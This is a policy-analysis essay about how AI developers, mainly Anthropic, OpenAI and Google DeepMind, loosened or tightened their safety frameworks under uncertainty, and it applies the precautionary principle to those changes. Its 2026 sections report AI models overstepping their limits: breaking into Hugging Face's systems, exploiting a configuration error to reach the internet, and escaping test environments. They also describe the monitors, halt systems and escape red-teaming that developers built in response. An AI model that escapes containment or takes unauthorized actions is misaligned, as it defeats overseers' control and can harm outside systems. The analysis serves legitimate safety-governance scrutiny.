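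Maximin therefore gives a clear answer when a developer wants to drop a biological safeguard that imposes little burden because it knows too little about the risk, and a doubtful one when the safeguard is a pause. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that any single rule captures what careful people do. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation that nobody can rank as stronger or weaker versions of one another. Safety frameworks also include precautions that can't be ranked this way, such as a wider buffer and an outside reviewer.

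### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid weighing the consequences of error. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. In 2000 Heather Douglas used studies of dioxin and cancer in rats to show that it arises earlier than Rudner had supposed. Pathologists had to decide whether borderline tissue samples showed tumors, so their judgment about which error was worse could affect the data.

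People who evaluate AI models make similar decisions. They must settle whether a partly correct laboratory protocol counts as a success, and how many attempts a model gets before they record a failure. Statistical convention may mislead them, because researchers normally start by assuming there is no effect and guard mainly against false alarms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this suits a science trying to keep falsehoods out of its body of knowledge, but in regulation, a false belief that something is safe can be disastrous. Persson (2016) lists cases where false negatives matter more than false positives among the circumstances that call for extra precaution. An uplift trial that finds no significant effect may have had too few participants, so a developer should not treat the result as reassurance.

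Rudner's argument also counts against using a single standard of evidence for two-way recalibration. If a mistaken loosening would do more harm than a mistaken tightening, loosening should require stronger evidence. But a developer that has already widened its buffer to account for this difference in harm would be counting it twice if it also demanded stronger evidence. Double counting also occurs when evaluators shade their results toward danger. Some philosophers object that discounting reassuring evidence corrupts people's beliefs over time. In a framework, it also makes the real size of the buffer impossible to know. Evaluators do better to report their best estimate and leave the caution to whoever sets the trigger.

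### When every option carries risk

In 2005 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything. If regulators must act against every possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative, they must also act against the risks that regulation creates. Allowing a drug may harm patients and banning it may leave them untreated, so the principle forbids both. Weaker versions, like the one adopted at Rio, avoid this contradiction, but Sunstein considers them trivial because everyone already accepts that action need not wait for absolute proof.

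History suggests that not everyone does. Regulators failed to act on asbestos because they lacked proof that it caused lung disease, and by the time the proof came, it was too late for many people. As for the contradiction, the economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein assumes, without saying so, that any risk at all triggers the principle and that acting is usually about as risky as not acting. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe threats, and in the historical cases the risks were seldom balanced. Randall does accept that a precaution should not leave people in more danger overall.

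The philosopher Daniel Steel's version of the precautionary principle builds this in. He first rejects any decision rule that would recommend inaction against a serious threat because of uncertainty alone. A specific precautionary rule then has three parts: a harm, a level of knowledge and a precaution. For example, a rule might require the ASL-3 safeguards if tests can no longer rule out that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Steel requires the parts to be proportional to one another, which he takes to mean that the rule must be consistent and efficient. A consistent rule does not also recommend against its own precaution, and efficiency means choosing the least burdensome precaution that passes this test. In practice, Steel would set a safety target first, then look for the least demanding level of knowledge that still produces a consistent rule.

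The ASL-3 rule meets the consistency requirement, since nobody has described a plausible way for a classifier to cause anything comparable to a pandemic. A rule requiring one company to halt is harder to justify this way. If an inability to rule out catastrophe is enough to require the halt, it is also enough to forbid it, because nobody can rule out that the halt would give the lead to a reckless rival. This is the contradiction Sunstein described. Steel's procedure removes the contradiction by requiring better evidence, until only one of the two dangers qualifies. Which one qualifies is a question of fact. Steel's principle also favors efficiency when a framework changes, so if a developer finds a cheaper safeguard that protects equally well, it recommends switching, even though a critic who counts safeguards might see the change as a loosening.

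Martin Peterson made a more formal objection in 2006, which Stewart restates and extends. Peterson first considers the rule that people should prefer the option less likely to end in catastrophe, and be indifferent if the chances are equal. Suppose two policies each carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, but the catastrophe would probably kill a billion people under one and a million under the other. The rule ranks the policies equally, which contradicts the plain principle that worse outcomes should be less likely. Advocates of the rule can avoid this contradiction by dropping the part about equal chances.

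Peterson also attacks a weaker precautionary principle that is harder to give up. If two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, it requires avoiding the one that is sufficiently more likely to do so. This conflicts with the belief that a large enough benefit can sometimes justify additional risk. Stewart proves that accepting even one such trade is enough to produce a contradiction. His proof also works when people cannot assign exact probabilities or compare every kind of value, the two cases where defenders had hoped the principle would be safe. A developer that always followed the principle would have to give up any model that appreciably increased the risk of catastrophe, whatever diseases it might help cure.

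Precaution can mean giving bad outcomes extra weight instead of prohibiting risky choices. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, allows people to do this while still counting the good outcomes. She imagines someone choosing between law, with a 99 percent chance of a success worth 1, and music, with a 10 percent chance of a success worth 10. Music has a slightly higher expected value, 1 to 0.99. A cautious person who squares the probability of success gets 0.98 for law and 0.1 for music. A large enough prize would still lead that person to choose music, so the calculation includes the benefits that caution gives up.

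Buchak argues that anyone who chooses on behalf of people whose attitudes to risk are unknown should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. AI developers expose billions of people to risks those people never agreed to, so her argument gives developers a good reason to lean toward caution. It helps less when both options could end in catastrophe, because the extra weight that cautious people give to the worst outcomes then counts against both.

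### Falling behind less careful rivals

The main risk of caution that developers cite is that a careful company will fall behind careless ones. Anthropic makes this argument in the introduction to its current policy.

1. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. Society should care about the total risk, and not about one company's share of it.
3. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.
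4. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

Conclusion: a pause by one company could make the world less safe, so no company should promise one unconditionally.

The first step is hard to dispute, but the second is a value judgment that courts do not always share. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker who becomes ill after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Some courts would hold every mine liable, even though no single mine's precautions would have prevented the illness.

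The last two steps are empirical and depend on whether rivals would carry on with weak safeguards, how long the careful company's lead is, how much its safety research needs the most advanced models, and whether it is in fact more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Anthropic says the situation it describes has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these facts. Suppose a catastrophe costs 100 and a pause costs 5.

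| | Pausing prevents a catastrophe | There is no danger | A rival causes a catastrophe either way | Pausing leads to a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company pauses | −5 | −5 | −105 | −105 |
| It continues | −100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |

The last column stands for Anthropic's fourth step, in which the company's research would have prevented the disaster.

Maximin recommends continuing, because the worst outcome is then −100 instead of −105. So the rule people usually consider the strictest form of precaution recommends against the pause, with or without the last column. A related rule, minimax regret, also ignores probabilities, but it compares how far each option could fall short of the best available choice. Without the last column, pausing falls short by at most 5 and continuing by as much as 95, so the company should pause. With the last column included, however unlikely it is, pausing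 can fall short by 105, so the rule recommends continuing.

Rough probabilities are more useful than either rule. On average, pausing is better if the chance that it prevents a catastrophe exceeds the chance that it leads to one by more than 5 percentage points. The chance that a rival causes a catastrophe whether or not the developer pauses does not affect this comparison, so the developer cannot justify continuing just by pointing out that others might cause one anyway. It has to show that its own pause would do harm, or would achieve too little to outweigh the drawbacks.

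Two recent models of rival countries suggest that a unilateral pause can achieve a good deal. In the simulation in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27 percent if both pause. The leader cannot pause for longer than 12 months without being overtaken. A joint pause could last 24 months and reduce the probability to 7 percent, but only if the danger ends once the first country has got through it. If the second country must still go through its own dangerous period, the probability is 79 percent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to work out when the leader does best to pause even though its rival keeps racing, and the answer depends on the size of the lead and the risk of catastrophe. These results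 may not apply to companies, and the figures depend heavily on the modelers' assumptions. Still, in both models the length of the lead limits a unilateral pause, which does not mean that such a pause is always futile.

Anthropic's policy makes a similar promise. If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

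The precautionary reply is much stronger when applied to a whole industry. If every developer must pause under the same conditions, the last two columns of the table mostly no longer apply. The worst result of pausing is then −5, compared with −100 for continuing, and maximin and minimax regret both favor the pause. The average also favors it if the danger is more than 5 percent likely. Those columns would apply again if a developer hid from the rule or was beyond its reach, so the rule's value depends on how well it is enforced.

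Anthropic's recommendations for the industry come close to the Wingspread principle. A developer would have to make a "strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, and ideally third parties would judge whether the argument is adequate. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet this standard itself for ordinary biological weapons. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, defend precaution as something a society adopts to avoid risks it finds morally unacceptable, rather than as a moral duty. On that view, precaution fits more naturally in a law than in one company's promise.

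### Tests cost less than pauses

Much of what the precautionary reply asks for would not slow a developer enough to let a rival overtake it. An additional test takes some staff time and computing, so Sunstein's objection applies only weakly, and Steel's efficiency requirement supports running the test. Even so, in October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between its comprehensive evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods.

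The larger burden of a test comes from what the developer has promised to do about the result. If a positive result means switching on a classifier, the burden remains small. If it means halting development, a more sensitive test makes a halt more likely, and the collective-action argument applies to the test as well. The advice to add tests rather than loosen thresholds is therefore easier to defend for biological misuse, where developers have a workable safeguard, than for dangers they can address only by halting development.

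### Who estimates the danger of falling behind

Stewart suggests a way to combine trade-offs with caution when people disagree about probabilities. Decision-makers first keep every option that is best on at least one reasonable set of probability estimates. They then work out each remaining option's average result on the estimates that are worst for it, and choose the option for which that result is best.

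Suppose a company's critics estimate a 20 percent chance that pausing would prevent a catastrophe, a 10 percent chance that a rival will cause one whether or not the company pauses, and a 2 percent chance that pausing would lead to one. The company's own estimates are 5, 10 and 10 percent. With the costs in the table, pausing averages −17 on the critics' figures and −25 on the company's, while continuing averages −30 and −15. Each option is best on one set of figures, so both pass the first step. The second step favors pausing, because its worst average is −25 and the worst for continuing is −30. But if the company doubles its estimate that pausing would lead to a catastrophe, from 10 to 20 percent, the worst average for pausing becomes −35, and the rule favors continuing.

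The company that makes this estimate also profits if it is high. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites the governance researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially with their commitments. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with safety frameworks in October 2025 considered competitors' models when judging their own risks. They warn that bias and commercial pressure may lead such companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their rivals'.

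The facts are also hard to establish. A company that wants to match a rival's weaker safeguards has to know that the rival's model is as capable, that its safeguards really are weaker, and that following suit would add little to the total risk. Anthropic could not be sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold, and it knows less about other companies' models. Even with perfect information, matching the rival might raise the total risk. A terrorist may not know which model is least protected, or may get more help from two models together. If each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent.

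Small concessions can also accumulate. If five companies in turn each accept a tenth more risk than the one before, the last accepts 61 percent more than the original level. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve frameworks, likewise warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively. A fixed baseline is one protection against this. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline of roughly 2023 technology from one that includes the riskiest models already available. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons uses the first kind, because its point of comparison is what a team could do with only the best models of 2023. But Anthropic's policy allows it to use the second kind when deciding whether to proceed despite high risk across the industry.

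Anthropic has put some checks on that decision. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the risk report. The report must also cover what the company knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information, but the trust can request one in other cases. Williams and Freund say Anthropic will meanwhile be "grading its own homework".

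A company's interest in a conclusion is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the company, though it does not make the conclusion false. Williams and Freund agree that the collective-action problem is real, and add that if Anthropic believes its own argument, it should press harder for regulation that binds everyone. They also list promises Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of ability. None of these would make Anthropic fall behind its competitors, so that danger does not explain why it left them out.

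## What developers changed when they cited uncertainty

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and it explained most of the changes. It made the policy less specific in October 2024 mainly because it was uncertain how to test models. It mainly cited competition when it dropped its commitment to pause, which was the largest loosening. It justified other loosenings by saying it now understood a danger better. The precautionary reply applies only to arguments from uncertainty, so its force depends on which reason a developer gave. OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026 while still unsure how dangerous its newest model was.

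### October 2024: figures give way to judgment

Anthropic's 2023 policy set exact figures for how it would test its models. Some were based on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. Another concerned elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced or relaxed most of these figures and changed two other rules.

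| Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Direction | Sharper test in its place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute | Estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results | The science cannot support a precise buffer | Looser | No |
| Use 1% of compute for elicitation | Match the effort expected of real adversaries | Specific methods go out of date | Unclear | In principle |
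| Specify the tests in advance | Make an affirmative case that the model is far enough from the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too conservative, and the best tests change often | Stricter burden of proof, but harder to check | Partly |
| Test fully at least every three months | Test fully at least every six months | Frequent rounds crowded out thorough testing | Looser | Anthropic promised better tests |
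| Self-replication ability triggers ASL-3 | The ability prompts more tests and faster preparation | Ability at that level does not need ASL-3 | Looser | Yes |

The new elicitation rule could be stricter than the old one, because a serious adversary might put in more work than 1 percent of compute would cover. But the new rule is harder to audit, because an auditor can look up how much compute a company used but can only guess how hard a terrorist group would try.

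The affirmative case shifted the burden of proof to the developer. Under fixed tests, a model that scored below the cutoff needed no further argument. Under the text in force in May 2025, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach any threshold, or else act as though it had reached one. The Wingspread principle would also put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic followed the new rule that same month, switching on the ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold.

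SaferAI objected that outsiders could no longer check Anthropic, which implies that the October revision weakened the link between "if" and "then". A company that chooses which evidence counts also has much control over when the "if" is met. Anthropic answered that it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. The decision on Claude Opus 4 supports Anthropic's answer, since the vaguer rule did lead to the safeguards. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if the safeguards did not exist and the rule required it to stop.

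The same revision widened an escape clause. In the 2023 version, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation. Anthropic did not list this change among the version's most notable. The change probably weakened the commitment more than any of the changes to testing did, and it was a response to competition rather than uncertainty.

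Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy helps explain the changes to testing. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. Staff had also replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

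A three-day delay is a weak argument for adding three months to the testing interval. A cautious drafter could have kept a quick test every three months and required a thorough one every six. Anthropic did keep routine preliminary tests, but mainly to determine whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested fully. If the model was not, no further testing was necessary.

For self-replication, Anthropic replaced a requirement with more testing, which is roughly what the precautionary reply recommends. By 2025 the checkpoint was the ability to complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. When a model reached it, Anthropic would start testing for more dangerous abilities and report on its progress. It would also "aim" to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or to be close to meeting it. The 2023 policy had required stronger safeguards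 at that point.

### The sixfold buffer

Anthropic chose the size of its buffer to suit its testing schedule. It ran a full round of tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so a model that finished one round just below the trigger could have almost four times as much effective compute by the next. If the threshold was at six times the effective compute of the trigger, Anthropic would still catch the model before it reached the threshold, with a factor of 1.5 to spare.

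Models also improve after their main training, through fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic had no way to convert these gains into effective compute, so it required a new round of testing every three months. Suppose, hypothetically, that these gains equal a threefold increase in effective compute every six months, or about 1.7-fold every three. Between rounds, a model could then advance by a factor of up to 4 × 1.7, or about 7, under the old schedule, and up to 4 × 3, or 12, under the new six-month schedule. On these figures, the sixfold buffer was slightly too small in 2023 and would have been half the necessary size after October 2024. The longer interval called for a wider buffer, but Anthropic stopped specifying the buffer's size.

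Anthropic did not know how large the buffer should be and could not show how large it was. It admitted that in one domain its staff had not designed the tests to establish a sixfold gap and had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk while models' abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that it might need quantitative predictions later, but its July 2026 policy still contains no figure.

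A precautionary drafter would have widened the buffer to allow for the error in measuring it. Suppose the evaluators' estimate of the gap is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which means a standard deviation of ln 3 on a logarithmic scale. To be 90 percent sure of a gap of at least sixfold, they must aim for

6 × 3^1.28 ≈ 25.

The wider buffer would require the safeguards earlier. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic uses as an example in its July 2026 policy, a model takes nearly eight months to cover the difference between a sixfold and a 25-fold gap. Anthropic switched on its biological safeguards in May 2025, so under the wider buffer it would have needed them by about September 2024. It was still building them a month after that. The wider buffer would therefore probably have forced Anthropic to hold back new models or finish the safeguards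 much sooner, a choice it avoided by dropping the figure.

A defender of Anthropic could object that if nobody can measure a sixfold gap, nobody can measure a 25-fold one either. But a rule could measure up from the last model that clearly lacked the dangerous ability, rather than down from a threshold that nobody can locate. It could require safeguards for any model with more than, say, four times that model's effective compute. Anyone with access to the training records could check whether the developer had complied. The rule would sometimes impose safeguards on harmless models, so it should let developers remove the safeguards once they have good evidence that a model is harmless.

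### Anthropic's revisions in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's later revisions gave a wider range of reasons.

| Date | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Direction | Sharper test in its place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | No separate threshold for helping state weapons programs | A threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced state programs | To show which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Tighter | Yes, but with safeguards still undefined |
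| March 2025 | Define the next level's tests by the time models reach the current level | Review all thresholds whenever the required safeguards go up | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels | Looser | No |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | It need not stop any sophisticated insider, or any insider compromised by a state | These insiders add little to the dangers in question | Looser | No |
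| February 2026 | Do not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Promise delay only in certain competitive situations | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Looser | No, but regular risk reports |
| February 2026 | Escalating safety levels for future models | Developers should make a strong argument for safety | Too early to specify tests or safeguards | Looser for Anthropic, demanding as advice to the industry | No |
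| May 2026 | Novel weapons: significant help toward damage far beyond COVID-19's | Ability to replace scarce experts, with damage comparable to COVID-19's or worse | To track the danger more closely | Disputed | A more detailed definition |

Anthropic justified the May 2025 security change by claiming knowledge rather than uncertainty. It argued that biological misuse becomes dangerous when many people have access to an unguarded model, and that such access is more likely to come from a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats all of a model's protections, than from theft. It also said that few employees could steal a model. This is a legitimate kind of argument for loosening a commitment, but Anthropic published no estimates to support it. A single insider who stole the weights and posted them online would also give everyone an unguarded model. The timing is also suspicious, since Anthropic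 narrowed the standard the same month it first had to meet it.

The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, made both kinds of change, and Anthropic gave separate reasons for them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 policy as stating that the safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if scaling outstripped the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. Anthropic dropped this commitment because of the collective-action problem. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

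Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that could automate AI research. The first is when it has a clear lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. It promises no delay if it lacks a clear lead and its competitors are not all careful, which is the situation it says it wants to prepare for.

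Anthropic cited uncertainty when it stopped setting out safety levels for future models. It said it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be needed, and that lists of controls had proved "overly rigid". It conceded that, without such detail, developers might differ widely over what counts as a good assessment of risk. The old text had little of this detail either, and Williams and Freund point out that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. But Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model that reached a threshold until it had described the safeguards for that threshold, so it had to wait as long as it didn't know what those safeguards should be. It could have kept that promise without knowing anything more about future safeguards, and according to the precautionary reply, it should have.

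Anthropic's reason for each change also implies what should lead it to reverse the change. If it had dropped the pause because its tests were unreliable, better tests would be a reason to restore it. Since it cited competition, it would need to see a change in its rivals' behavior or in the law before restoring the pause. But Chris Painter, METR's policy director, says in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* that the rewrite shows Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode", because methods of assessing and reducing risk are falling behind the models. If he is right, uncertainty motivated the whole rewrite, and the precautionary reply applies to the pause as well.

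Anthropic gave no reason for some of its changes to the policy. Williams and Freund note that it dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, along with cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these dangers were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Within six months, cyberattacks by AI models had become the industry's most pressing safety problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says it is odd that cyberattacks are still missing from Anthropic's main list of dangers, though he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough.

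Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals, in place of the old commitments. The roadmap has a mild rule against loosening: Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it failed to achieve it. One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with payment programs covering its biological classifiers. The system gave Anthropic a better way to test an existing safeguard, but it did not replace any of the commitments about what to do when a safeguard is missing.

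It can be hard to say whether a revision tightens or loosens a commitment. Anthropic, for example, has defined its threshold for novel weapons in three ways. In March 2025, the threshold covered substantial help to a state program, even if that help only accelerated existing work. From February 2026, it covered significant help to any serious threat actor, but only with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Since May 2026, a model reaches the threshold if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists, and the weapons need only be capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19.

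A model now crosses the threshold if it lets such a team build a weapon as deadly as COVID-19 without recruiting a specialist, which would not have been enough in February. If a model instead helped a team that already has a specialist work five times faster on a much deadlier weapon, it would probably have crossed the February threshold but may not cross the current one. Mowshowitz objects to this narrowing because the new wording covers only models that can replace scarce expertise. A precautionary drafter could have kept both definitions and let either one trigger the safeguards. Anthropic left the new wording unchanged in July 2026.

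### OpenAI and Google DeepMind before 2026

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, limited the release and further development of models according to their risk, as AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarizes. OpenAI would not release a model that it rated above medium risk. Under the April 2025 version, Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI would consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

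When OpenAI changed "medium" to "high", it also changed what it was rating. The 2023 rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good safeguards could be rated medium and released. The 2025 framework rates the model's abilities and then requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Whether the new rule is looser depends on what OpenAI considers sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by a critic of the revision, calls the standard for high-risk models very vague and says nobody can tell how much assurance would be enough.

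OpenAI promised new Safeguards Reports explaining how it had checked its safeguards. It also called the framework a living document that it expected to update as it learned more. The provision about rivals, like Anthropic's escape clause, is instead justified by competition, and better tests at OpenAI would not make it unnecessary.

Google DeepMind gave up a fixed testing schedule too. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In the February 2025 version, it promised only regular tests, but provided for more frequent tests or a different alert level if rapid progress made the safety buffer inadequate. Anthropic's October 2024 revision contained no comparable instruction to be more cautious about the buffer if progress sped up.

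The three companies responded differently to uncertainty about persuasion. Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments. OpenAI had included it in 2023, but in April 2025 moved it from its framework to its terms of service and user monitoring. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, while it was still working out how to measure such manipulation. A developer can therefore write a provisional threshold for a danger it doesn't understand. Google DeepMind may have to move its threshold later, which a ban on loosening would make difficult.

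### OpenAI's pauses and new rules in 2026

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI concluded from preliminary evidence that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

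OpenAI acted without waiting for better evidence. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it applied its strictest security rules to Astra and extended its monitoring to all of the model's tool use. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. By September 1 it had enough evidence to confirm the rating, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls Astra the first model the company has placed at that level.

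Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, if the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff from safety, security and research have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they are unsure whether the breach is real. OpenAI can still overrule an alarm, as it could under the 2023 framework that Collman and colleagues criticized, but its staff must now prove the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

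OpenAI presented these changes as part of a wider revision and said they were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

A second pause followed within weeks. On September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument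 from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described this as a goal to work toward, because each new level of ability makes models harder to predict, and said it was developing a framework to formalize the practice.

In November, OpenAI set out the stricter regime in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release. Frontier models train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's own models keep trying to escape from the test environments. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If that system fails, output from the frontier research models also stops. OpenAI says it has also held back models, including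 GPT-6.1 Astra, to give itself more time to meet its standards.

These substantial tightenings, made under uncertainty about both the models and the safeguards, show that a living document can become stricter. But OpenAI acted after its models had escaped their test environments. According to the precautionary reply, developers should allow for such failures in advance. On the day OpenAI published its November account, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from testing.

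Anthropic also paused in 2026, although in February it had dropped its general commitment to do so. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July, one of which involved unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a second pause on November 30, in the general release of new advanced models, so that safety and security could keep up with development.

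Karnofsky had argued that a company can act cautiously without having promised to, and both pauses support his claim. They are less reassuring to critics who wanted a commitment, because Anthropic decided for itself when to stop and could also decide when to resume. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still opposes halting AI development as a whole, though he wants the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation to slow it and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has already taken and hopes to formalize over time. A developer can abandon such steps without revising its framework until it writes them into it.

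## Whether more or sharper tests can settle the uncertainty

According to the precautionary reply, developers should improve a bad test instead of loosening the rule that depends on it. This assumes that somebody can build a better test in time. Biology is a good place to check that assumption because researchers there have run a trial that put novices in a laboratory. The trial was much more realistic than any quiz, but it took eight months from the first session to publication, and its main result is consistent with both a large benefit from AI and no benefit.

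### Why passing a test shows so little

A rule-out test is useful only while models fail it. Epoch AI, a research group, describes one such test, which consists of practically relevant virology questions whose answers are not supposed to be available online. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. While models scored lower than that, developers could reasonably argue that the danger was small. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94 percent of the experts.

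Some invented numbers show what a developer loses at that point. Suppose it thinks a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass the test 98 percent of the time. If only 10 percent of harmless models pass, a failure lowers the probability of danger to below 1 percent and a pass raises it to 71 percent. If 90 percent of harmless models pass, a failure would still lower the probability to about 5 percent, but hardly any model fails. A pass raises it only to 21 percent, so the developer learns almost nothing from one.

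Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 gives test results for what the company calls the zone of ambiguity. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 percent on the virology questions, more than twice the experts' average. All of Anthropic's models now beat the experts, so the company reports this score only to show the trend. Opus 4.6 also beat people on all four parts of a broader set of biology research questions, and scored 0.91 on a long virology task, above the trigger of 0.8. Anthropic nevertheless judged that its models added a "very low but not negligible" amount to the risk of a biological catastrophe.

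It gave three reasons why it is hard to judge real danger from high scores. Nobody knows how skilled the attackers would be. Experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people pick up by working in a laboratory and can't easily write down. And testers have to use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Harder questions would not remove any of these difficulties.

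Harder questions can still show whether models are improving. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in current biology tests no longer provide useful information, but that some difficult ones still separate stronger models from weaker ones. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. This helps developers compare models, which is how Anthropic now makes most of its decisions. Since Claude Opus 4, it has required the ASL-3 safeguards for any model of similar or greater general ability, and it reserves its expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 likewise concludes that the model does not exceed the abilities of the company's most capable model. These comparisons cost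 less than trials, but they can't establish how dangerous a new model is unless Anthropic already knows how dangerous the older one is.

### Trials with novices

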